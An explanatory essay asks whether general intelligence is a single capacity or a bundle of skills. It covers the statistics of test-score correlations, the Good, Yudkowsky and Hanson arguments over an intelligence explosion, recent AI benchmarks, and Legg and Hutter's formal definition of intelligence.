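# General Intelligence: One Capacity or a Bundle of Skills

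## What the dispute is about and the statistics it uses

General intelligence is the supposed capacity that lets a mind do well at many different kinds of task, including kinds it has never practised. Psychologists have argued since 1904 over whether human test scores are evidence of such a capacity, and AI researchers have taken up the argument. On the unitary view, one capacity drives performance in all domains, so raising it improves performance in all of them. On the bundle view, intelligence is many competences, each of which has to be built or learned separately.

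Which of these views is right matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. If the unitary view is right, an AI that became good at AI research would also become better at medicine, law and engineering, whereas under the bundle view it might become an excellent AI researcher without improving much at anything else.

Each view seems to fit a different AI system. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Claude Fable 5.2, a language model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is much less specialized. In Anthropic's own results, reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it beat the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 at almost every capability tested. On FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark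 (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models), it scored 69.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed ahead of it on AutomationBench, though. Other new models are uneven too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall across eleven professional domains but judged it bad at software engineering.

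Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a possible world for each view in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, developers can only improve a single ability, and improving it makes their model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, each needing completely unrelated work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities. AlphaGo looks like a product of the contingent world. The early language models looked more like products of the deep one, since their developers trained them only to predict the next word of ordinary web text and they overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. But a table of benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

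Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. LeCun and three co-authors have since made the case at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution fitted humans to a narrow band of tasks, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They point out that a fairly simple computer program can now beat Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected that a brain, like the idealised computer known as a Turing machine, can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and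 data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

That is a fair reply, but Carlsen's weakness beside a machine shows only how far human ability reaches. It doesn't show whether, within that range, improvement at one thing spreads to others, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves hope for AI systems that can apply what they have learned to new tasks without further training. How high an ability reaches is also separate from how broad it is. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

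### Four claims that people run together

The ranking claim, the weakest claim for general intelligence, is that people or AI systems can be placed on one scale that predicts most of their test scores. Epoch AI has built such a scale for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives a model's expected score at any point on the index. The units are a convention (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so the index ranks models and predicts their scores but does not measure a natural amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in smartness as the step from 85 to 100.

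The common-cause claim is that one underlying mechanism produces the scale. This can be false even if the ranking claim is true. Suppose the richest laboratory buys training data for law, coding and biology. Its models will lead in all three fields, and a single scale will predict their scores well, even though the three abilities are unrelated inside the model. The laboratory's money is a kind of common cause, but it is not a capacity of the model.

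The transfer claim is that improving performance in one domain also improves it in untrained domains. A common cause does not guarantee this. Suppose a neural network's size were the common cause of all its scores. Training the network on chess problems would not change its size, so its other scores would stay the same.

The self-improvement claim is that the same capacity that improves also produces the improvement, so gains lead to further gains across all skills. Transfer between skills can happen without this. Practice at mathematics might make a model better at physics and coding while people still do the AI research, or while the supply of chips determines how fast AI improves, whatever the model can do.

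An intelligence explosion that raises all abilities needs self-improvement, so that each gain helps produce the next, and transfer, so that gains spread beyond the abilities being worked on. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (Noeri, 2026) describes something close to self-improvement without transfer. Noeri, a start-up, begins with an openly available model and has an automated loop improve its data, its software and the model itself for one customer's use case. On PRBench, a benchmark of finance and law tasks, the company reports 66.0% for its best system against 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. These are the vendor's own figures and deserve caution. Even if they are accurate, the process produces a separate specialist for each problem.

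A defender of the bundle view could still expect a broad intelligence explosion, because a very good automated researcher might build the missing skills one at a time. But it would have to find the data and computing power for each. Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world, every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for". The mathematician I. J. Good and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an explosion, while the economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden one. They disagreed largely over whether gains require this much separate work.

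None of this strictly requires the common-cause claim. Transfer could happen through direct links between skills, without a single capacity underlying them, as when learning to read helps a child with word problems in arithmetic. But most of the published evidence consists of correlations between test scores, and understanding which of the four claims they can support requires a little statistics.

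### Correlation, components and share of variance

Suppose a thousand people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. To compare the two, a statistician first standardizes each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the average. Each test then has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The correlation between the tests, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the scores move together. At r = 0, a straight-line rule based on vocabulary scores doesn't help predict arithmetic scores. At r = 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average in vocabulary tend to score half a standard deviation above average in arithmetic. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

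A correlation depends partly on who is being measured. In a group of six-year-olds and adults, arithmetic scores would correlate strongly with shoe size. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, based only on how the models ranked, and warned that part of this comes from differences in the models' ages. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer of two models released six years apart will score higher on nearly any test.

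With 39 benchmarks there are 741 pairs, too many to take in, so principal component analysis reduces them to a few numbers. Three tests can be pictured as the three dimensions of a room, with each test-taker as a point in it. According to the guide to Lertap 5, a program for analysing test results, the cloud of points is shaped like a soccer ball if the tests are uncorrelated, and stretches into an American football and then a cigar as the correlations rise. The first principal component is the line that runs the length of the cigar. Arithmetically, it is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen to spread the test-takers out as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always increase the spread.) A test's loading is its correlation with the component. The component's share of variance is its own variance divided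 by the sum of the tests' variances.

The calculation is short when all the tests are alike. Take k tests and let every pair correlate at r, where r is positive. No test is special, so the best weights are equal, and each must be 1/√k. Adding up k standardised scores gives a variance of k from the scores themselves plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. The weights divide that sum by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance of k standardised tests is k. The first component's share is therefore

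(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If three tests all correlate at r = 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%, of their total variance, and each test has a loading of about 0.82 on it.

A figure like 67% can be roughly predicted from the average correlation and the number of tests, so it adds little new information about the mind. The formula rearranges to r + (1 − r)/k, which is the correlation plus a term that shrinks as tests are added. At r = 0.5, the share falls from 67% with three tests to 55% with ten and 50.5% with a hundred. Three tests with no correlation at all still give 33%. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, using their average in the formula gives a minimum for the share, and the true value is often not far above it.

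Factor analysis is an older, closely related method that treats each score as a hidden common factor plus a part specific to that test. It counts only the common part, so the same three tests would give a share of 50%. The general factor (g, in research on humans) is the single dimension that best summarises a positive manifold in this way. It is a summary of correlations and not by itself a cause.

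*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Shalizi, is about how little it takes to produce a general factor. Whenever all the correlations in a set are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor with positive loadings on every test. Shalizi generated a thousand sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, and 29% when he kept the correlations below 0.5. The share followed the size of the correlations, as expected from the formula.

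### The same correlations from different causes

A positive manifold, in which all the tests correlate positively, does not guarantee that one dimension is enough to describe them. Take four tests, two verbal and two spatial, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 across the pairs. The first component takes 52.5% of the variance, but the second takes 42.5%, so ranking people on the first alone would badly mispredict the scores of those who are good with words and poor with shapes. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer argued in Cato Unbound (2007) that believers in g have to show that the relations among tests have one dimension, and that positive correlations are not enough to show this.

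Even if one dimension fits perfectly, the cause is still an open question. The table shows two ways to make three tests from abilities that are independent of one another and equally variable.

| | One shared ability | Overlapping abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 draws on | G and P | A and B |
| Test 2 draws on | G and Q | B and C |
| Test 3 draws on | G and R | C and A |
| Correlation between any two tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
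| First component's share | 67% | 67% |
| Raising one ability lifts | all three tests (if G), otherwise one | two tests |

The left-hand column has a real general ability, G, while the right-hand column has no ability that enters all three tests. In both cases, any two tests share half of what they draw on, so the correlations are identical. If the abilities follow a bell curve, no analysis of these three tests could distinguish the two cases, however many people took them.

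The economics blog Noahpinion (2013) describes a case with two unrelated abilities in which nearly every test uses both. Even if a researcher happened to find one pure test of each ability, those two tests would not correlate with each other but would correlate with all the others, and the single zero in a large table would probably be mistaken for measurement error. Adding tests would expose the second ability only if they included a whole group of pure ones.

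None of this counts against a common cause. Shalizi compares the factor method to a watch stopped at twelve. The watch is no evidence that it is noon, but it could still be noon.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Correlations come from recording scores without changing anything, while interventional evidence comes from changing one thing and seeing what else changes. The two cases differ only in the last row of the table, and a researcher can observe that difference only by raising an ability.

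Correlations are the right kind of evidence for the ranking claim because the claim is about prediction. When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, the first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. Only one other component stood out from what random data would give, and that one was borderline. This is decent support for placing language models on one scale. However, Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own domain, and AlphaGo would be one such case.

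Correlations between test scores can count against the claim that they have a single common cause, but cannot establish it. If there were a single cause, removing its influence should leave no correlation between the tests, so a researcher who finds substantial correlation left over can reject the simple version of the claim. Finding none is much weaker evidence in its favor, as the table shows. To establish the claim, supporters need to propose a mechanism, and someone needs to alter it and see whether all the scores change together.

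Testing the transfer claim requires training in one domain, measuring performance in others, and comparing the results with those of test-takers who had no such training. A new model release is not a clean test because the developer has usually changed the training data, computing power and methods all at once. Developers are also buying specialised training material for particular industries, which might mean that skills do not spread by themselves, but would also make sense if they spread very well. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that has not leaked into training data, and checking whether it follows the general scale. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot say what would count as unusual.

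Testing the self-improvement claim requires AI systems that do AI research. The test is whether a model that is better at research produces a larger improvement in the next model, and whether that improvement extends to subjects the research did not target. Kan and colleagues score eleven domains, including one called recursive self-improvement, but a model could score well in that domain and still add little to its successor if computing power were the limiting factor.

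## Arguments for one self-improving capacity and for many separate skills

People argued about an intelligence explosion for decades before any AI system could do AI research, so they had to argue from definitions, human evolution and the history of technology. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the original argument in 1965, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes it. It has four steps:

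1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good defined his machine as one that beats people at everything. Such a machine also beats them at designing machines, whether it has one capacity or ten thousand separate skills. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the unitary view to the bundle view, because the two views disagree about how a machine could acquire such broad ability.

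The explosion also might not follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. A machine might design a successor slightly better than itself, which designs one that is better by even less, until the improvements become negligible. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

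### How large the returns have to be

Yudkowsky calls this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI does some mental work, uses it to get better algorithms or more computing power, and can then do more mental work. Suppose raising a machine's ability by one unit lets it design a successor with a further k units. The gains add up to 1 + k + k² + k³ + .... If k is 0.5, the total stays below 2 units. If k is 1, as Chalmers's thesis requires, each generation adds as much as the last. If k is above 1, each generation adds more than the last.

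Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first human-made self-sustaining reaction, at the University of Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The physicists could control the reaction only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that decayed slowly. If all the neutrons had come immediately, the same k would have doubled their number every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion needs large returns from fast reinvestment, such as an AI rewriting its own software. Building a chip factory would be a slower way to reinvest.

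Yudkowsky also describes a case where the process dies out. Many search problems grow exponentially, and researchers find the easy improvements first, so the return might be only the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invested 1,000 units of work would then get back about 6.908. If it reinvested those as well, its return would rise to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. In an intermediate case, which he attributes to Robin Hanson while noting that he hadn't checked, k is slightly above 1. AI systems then speed up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.

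This arithmetic does not involve breadth. A program that was good only at improving programs like itself could have a k above 1 and never learn any medicine. Yudkowsky's case for breadth relies partly on his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. The chess computer Deep Blue steered the board towards winning positions, but it could optimize in only one domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The word "efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also produces designs in many domains, but very slowly.

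The definition describes what a unitary capacity would do, but it can't show that one exists. Yudkowsky warns that his definition is already part of his theory. His evidence comes from human evolution.

### The step from chimpanzee to human

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy, and Yudkowsky notes that only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Over that time, natural selection favoured people who could make bows and arrows and outwit other people. It can hardly have favoured a talent for programming computers, yet the same brains can do that, as well as play chess and discover the laws of gravity. A fairly modest change to the brain, selected because it helped with a few tasks, seems to have helped in unrelated domains too.

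Human evolution provides the best argument for the unitary view because it resembles a transfer experiment. Brains improved on one set of problems and then turned out to be better at others. But this happened in only one species, with no control group. A larger brain could hold a larger general capacity or just more separate skills, and we can't tell from fossils which happened.

Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that the returns did not shrink as brains improved. By his dates, the step from Australopithecus to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken longer. He admits that these are only three named points on the fossil record, and that one could fairly ask how he knows the two steps were equally large. He answers that the graph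 of brain size over time looks like a straight line or curves slightly upwards.

Another argument is that the brain's evolution would have slowed almost to a stop if improvements to the brain had quickly become less valuable, and it did not. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the time is about 8,750 generations.

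The brain's energy use, about 20% of a person's total, supports the same conclusion. If extra thinking had been nearly worthless to our ancestors, a more efficient brain design would have led to smaller brains that did the same work on less food, but brains grew instead.

These arguments count against models in which progress on brains needs exponentially growing effort. But they are based on the number of surviving descendants, which is very different from ability in each domain. Yudkowsky concedes that if people tended to choose partners who seemed even slightly cleverer, a small mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one, and an AI working on protein structures would get no such benefit. He also concedes that selection for intelligence probably became much stronger among our ancestors, so much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may reflect more selection rather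 than bigger returns on each improvement.

### How much of the gap is culture

The cultural argument for the bundle view starts from the fact that most of what a modern person can do depends on knowledge that earlier people built up. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are also many more people than chimpanzees, and people can talk and write. The achievements of civilization are therefore a poor measure of what one brain can do. Yudkowsky compares the problem to an investment portfolio with a known total return, where crediting more of the return to stocks leaves less to credit to bonds. In the same way, crediting more of human achievement to accumulated knowledge leaves less to credit to individual brains.

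Comparing the eleventh century with the twenty-first strengthens the cultural argument. Some researchers suspect slight genetic change even over that period, but brains can't have changed much, while what people can do with them has changed enormously. Nearly all of the difference must be accumulated content, including tools and institutions.

If that is right, the jump from chimpanzee to human might not be repeatable, because learning to pass on knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once. After that, larger or better brains would bring more ordinary gains, and an AI with a better brain than ours would not have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees.

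The natural reply is that learning a culture itself requires a general ability to learn. Yudkowsky suggests that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly to one another through a brain-computer interface, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Human children learn algebra, carpentry and table manners with the same brain, so whatever evolution added seems to work on nearly any subject.

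The reply shows that brains matter, but it is less clear that they provide a general capacity. If chimpanzees lacked only language, they could learn almost nothing that humans teach through language, and one narrow deficit would look like a general one. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He meant to illustrate how much the hidden algorithms of the human brain do, but one would expect the same result if the chimpanzee were missing language and not much else.

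Yudkowsky's second reply is that humans might have barely crossed the threshold. People share knowledge slowly, by speaking and writing, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills perfectly and run thousands of duplicates of their best thinker. A critic can answer that going from no sharing to a little might be worth far more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky points to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger returns than either. This is a good point against a single threshold, but the printing press didn't change anybody's brain. It is therefore evidence of large returns from spreading content, which is closer to Hanson's view of progress than to Yudkowsky's.

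He also objects more generally that the cultural argument works only if all the big one-time gains are in the past. Humans can't add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own mental code, and a species as young as ours is unlikely to have used up every possible large improvement. This seems right as an argument that another jump is possible, but it doesn't show whether that jump would spread across all domains.

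### Hanson's case for many small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts with some later ones. Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

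The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team built such tools, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones build up slowly across a large community of builders and users.

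Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because better software did not improve the engineers' brains, which they relied on most. Suppose instead that someone asks an AI to write a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and approach its next problem with a better memory. Inventing agriculture or science never let people redesign their own brains this way.

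This is a difference between an AI and Engelbart's laboratory, so the failure of one team in the 1960s is weak evidence about AI. AI systems now do some AI research themselves, which is a closer test. But in Yudkowsky's memory example, the improvement spreads to every skill only if the AI uses the same memory algorithm for everything. An AI with separate mechanisms for chess, conversation and chemistry would have to improve each one. The example therefore assumes something close to the common-cause claim.

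Hanson doubted this, and in a 2010 post he mocked the idea with a story about cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, largely because of how the city is organized, and nobody really understands why that organization works so well. Hanson imagined some very clever people discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities, designing a perfect one, earning trillions from it and using the money to take over the world. He said nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get many details right, and no single insight supplies them all. He thought minds were similar, with many parts that depend on each other in intricate ways. His 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion" makes a similar joke about a grand theory of how to make everything better.

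Hanson raises the same doubt more soberly in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which a typical explosion scenario begins with a small team finding one big innovation in the architecture of AI software. If intelligence is mostly details, such an innovation may not exist.

The best objection to the city analogy is that brains seem to have improved enormously without evolution redesigning most of their parts. Human and chimpanzee brains share the vast majority of their neural architecture, and Yudkowsky calls human intelligence icing on a chimpanzee cake. If human intelligence had required thousands of interdependent details to change together, a few million years would not have been enough. Hanson could answer that culture supplied the details afterwards.

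Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team spent many years writing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat thought that content was the bottleneck in AI and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting empty architectures. Hanson was sympathetic, and noted that if people overrate architecture, an intelligence explosion based on better architecture becomes less plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but nearly all of Cyc's apparent knowledge would turn out to be words. Hanson replied that the test was unfair, since a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard were replaced with a random label.

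Language models have since partly supported both of their views. The models needed an enormous amount of content, as Lenat had expected, but one kind of learning system picked it up from ordinary text, so nobody had to enter it piece by piece. A general learner still needs material to learn from in every domain, and there is far more text about programming, for example, than about repairing a particular old boiler. If the supply of material is what limits an AI, a better learning algorithm will help it in every subject, but by very different amounts.

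Hanson also argued from the history of growth. He counted three times in the last few million years when growth sped up greatly and stayed fast: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had no such effect. In 2013 he granted that AI systems that redesign their own minds would be a new factor, but he thought one more was unlikely to set off a sudden takeover by a single system. He also noted that the gains had been shared more equally with each speedup. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

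Three events are not many to draw a trend from. Hanson has also predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year, but he doubts that one system could do this alone by finding something all the others lack.

### Specialists and generalists

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis made some of the same arguments in a public exchange in December 2025. LeCun said "we suck" at chess because human brains don't have the memory to explore an enormous tree of possible moves, as a computer can. Hassabis replied that we should be amazed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering (quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

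This is the chimpanzee argument again, which is stronger than Hassabis's comparison of brains to Turing machines. Although Yudkowsky is on the unitary side, he had already explained why that comparison doesn't help. A person incapable of understanding linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain step by step on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse would pass the same theoretical test, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason.

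Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. Despite their quarrel, he and LeCun also partly agree about today's technology. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both doubted large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Someone can believe that general intelligence exists without believing that a particular kind of system has it.

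LeCun's paper with Goldfeder and colleagues contains a stronger argument for specialization than the one about chess. A system has limited computing power and parameters, so spreading them over many tasks leaves less for each. Training on some tasks can also make a system worse at others when the tasks require different changes to the same parameters, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, made dramatic progress because its developers built it for that one job. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either, unless it contained something like separate specialists. They note that some large models already work a bit like this, sending each query to a subset of their parameters.

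The argument is convincing when two systems have equal resources and the tasks have little in common. But as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. Protein folding and laundry folding share very little structure, but mathematics and programming probably share a great deal. We can't judge how common such overlap is among useful tasks from an example chosen to have none.

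Developers also don't give specialist and generalist models equal resources. A company that can sell a broad model to everybody may spend many times more on it than anyone would spend on a specialist, and the generalist may then outperform the specialist even in the specialist's own field. The specialist would still do better with the same budget, but there may be nobody willing to pay for it.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with the speed at which a system adapts to important new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed something similar, but he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", a phrase they consider self-contradictory. Some of the disagreement is clearly about the word, because a system that quickly learned almost any useful task would have the ability that defenders of general intelligence care about, whatever its makers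 called it. The rest is about whether one learning system could do this or whether it would take a collection of them. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a collection.

### Whether minds fit on one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. An essay published by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, compares the usual ranking of minds to the medieval Great Chain of Being, which put beasts at the bottom, then men, angels and God. Its author points out that intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and primates, and that evolution typically favors several small brains over one big one. Yudkowsky would point to humans as the exception. None of the millions of poisonous species has taken over the world by having the best poison, but humans got far ahead of other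 species by thinking.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There is no natural way to weight the many possible goals and environments, so two similarly plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. Humans do badly in most possible environments, such as the deep sea or the centre of a star. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make, so neither a silly error nor a high IQ score settles whether an AI has general intelligence.

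They also argue that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on measuring intelligence on a single scale, because a graph of intelligence shooting upwards over time needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

The choice of weights matters less when the abilities correlate strongly. Suppose two researchers each average ten tests to produce an intelligence score, and they have no tests in common. If all twenty tests correlate with each other at r = 0.5, the correlation between the two scores is 10r/(1 + 9r), or 0.91, so the researchers will mostly agree about who scores higher. If the tests correlate at only 0.1, the two scores correlate at 0.53 and the researchers will often disagree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no weighting is uniquely correct, but researchers have to measure whether this causes problems, and the answer could easily differ between a group of humans, a group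 of language models, and a mixed group of humans, language models and dolphins.

The choice of weights doesn't matter if a new system is better than the old one at every task, because it then scores higher under any formula that gives every task some positive weight. In a broad intelligence explosion, new systems would improve in this way, at least on the tasks people care about, so one could happen even without a single true scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky recommends reasoning about quantities that people can observe, and remarks that if something can build a Dyson sphere (a structure that encloses a star to capture its energy), it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent.

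### Which claims the arguments depend on

The table sets the arguments against the ranking, common-cause, transfer and self-improvement claims.

| Argument | What it depends on | What its evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Self-improvement, with breadth already in the definition | None of the four claims |
| Yudkowsky on human evolution | Transfer and self-improvement | Transfer, weakly |
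| Accumulated culture | Most human ability being learned content | Doubt that one capacity explains the human lead |
| Hanson on tools, cities and growth | Progress needing many separate insights | Doubt about sudden self-improvement by one system |
| Goldfeder and colleagues on specialists | Limited resources and little overlap between tasks | Limits on transfer |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel on strange intelligence | No natural weighting of tasks | Doubt about ranking very different kinds of mind |

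No row supports the common-cause claim. Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence comes closest, but it would look the same if natural selection had improved several kinds of brain circuit at once. It is also weak evidence about self-improvement, because natural selection improved human brains from outside. To argue from this to an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky has to assume that a mind working on itself would find the same improvements at least as easily. His main reason is that engineers can plan ahead and evolution can't, but nobody had an example to check the assumption against.

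The objections to a single scale barely weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, since an AI could improve at everything even if there were no one right way to add up its abilities. Hanson's objection is more serious because it concerns the size of the gains. If each skill needs thousands of insights of its own, an automated AI researcher has a great many to find, though it may find them quickly.

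Yudkowsky's account does not strictly require an AI that is general from the start. In a footnote he considers one with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* and a special talent for programming. He says it isn't obvious that such a system couldn't improve itself to the human level if it ran fast enough, since blind evolution produced the same improvement. That AI would use a narrow skill to build the general capacity. Whether this is possible depends on whether a programmer can build a general capacity, and the arguments from evolution and history do not settle that.

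## What formal definitions of intelligence can settle

The arguments from evolution and history leave open whether anyone can build a general capacity, partly because they describe that capacity only in words. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define it mathematically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions that psychologists had offered and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

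Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. One example is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins fall.
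- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
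- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives an environment that takes 10 bits to describe a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula that also fits the four numbers gives 58.

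The weights add up to at most 1, and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so every agent gets a score between 0 and 1. The score is a single number because Legg and Hutter add the weighted rewards together, and they could do the same for a machine made of ten thousand unrelated programs.

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards breadth. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complicated environment among countless others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw and did, and usually repeats whichever action has led to the best rewards. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every possible environment, judges how likely each is given the history so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

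### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding K requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output, which means checking all the shorter programs. Some of these run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them in advance. K is therefore not computable, and neither are Υ and AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. One possible substitute for K also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo used it to build a test in which people continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j. But his test only measures how well people spot patterns, while Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well an agent acts.

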